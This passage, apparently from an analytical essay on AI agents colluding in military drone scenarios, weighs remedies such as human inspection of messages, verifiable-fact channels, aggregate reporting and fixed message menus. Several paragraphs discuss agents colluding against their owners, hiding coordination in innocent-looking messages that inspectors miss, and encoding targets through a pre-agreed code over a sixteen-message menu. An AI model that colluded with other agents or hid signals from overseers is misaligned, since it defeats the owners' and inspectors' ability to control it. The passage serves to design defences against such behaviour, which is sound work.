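One remedy is to have someone read the messages. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, the warning about an overseer lowered the average trade price from 90.52 to 86.24, slightly below the price without any messages. When the sellers were also under pressure to make a profit, the warning made almost no difference (96.16 compared with 96.26). A military system whose owner is about to lose may be under similar pressure.

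Inspection also works only if the inspector can recognise collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look harmless, so even an inspector who sees everything may miss it. The opposite problem arose with the Qwen traders, whose messages looked collusive although their trading did not.

Who inspects the channel also matters. If A's and B's systems were colluding against their owners' wishes, officers on each side could look for signs of it. If A and B themselves wanted to attack C, their officers would be no help, and C would need access to the channel or an inspector it trusted. But A may be unwilling to reveal where its drones are if C is listening. Public channels can also make a failed reassurance more damaging, which is why Gyarmathy and Lukyanov generally prefer private ones.

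Another remedy is to limit what the systems can say. Freitag and colleagues' results suggest that a channel carrying only verifiable facts about the past would be of little use to a cartel. But in the storm story, it would let A's system report where its drones had been, not promise that they would be back on their loop in ninety seconds. That promise is soft information, and it is what B's system most needs.

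*Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a different kind of limit, from competition law. Firms may legally share aggregate figures, perhaps through a third party, because collusion is thought to be difficult if nobody can identify the firm that cut its price. At the shoal, the equivalent would be a monthly count of incidents that did not name the side responsible. This would make it harder for A and B to enforce a pact against C, but just as hard for them to enforce a truce with each other.

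Limiting the systems to a fixed menu of messages has smaller drawbacks. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared free text with structured messages in bargaining between buyers and sellers. The main pattern in how they divided the gains held without free text, though sellers run by some models did better with it. In the shoal example, a form with fields for position, reason and time of return would be enough to tell the storm story.

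A fixed menu of messages is a better defence against hostile text than against collusion. Suppose the channel allows only sixteen messages. If A and B have agreed on a code beforehand, a sequence of six can specify any minute of the day and any of 10,000 targets, because it has more than 16 million possible forms. But if B's engineers have tested all sixteen messages in advance, A has very little room to write something that disrupts B's system. A short program could reject any other message before it reached the model. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential for agents that have to handle many kinds of task, and a crisis may well involve a task that nobody planned for. If A's drones develop a fault that isn't on the menu, A's system cannot explain it to B.
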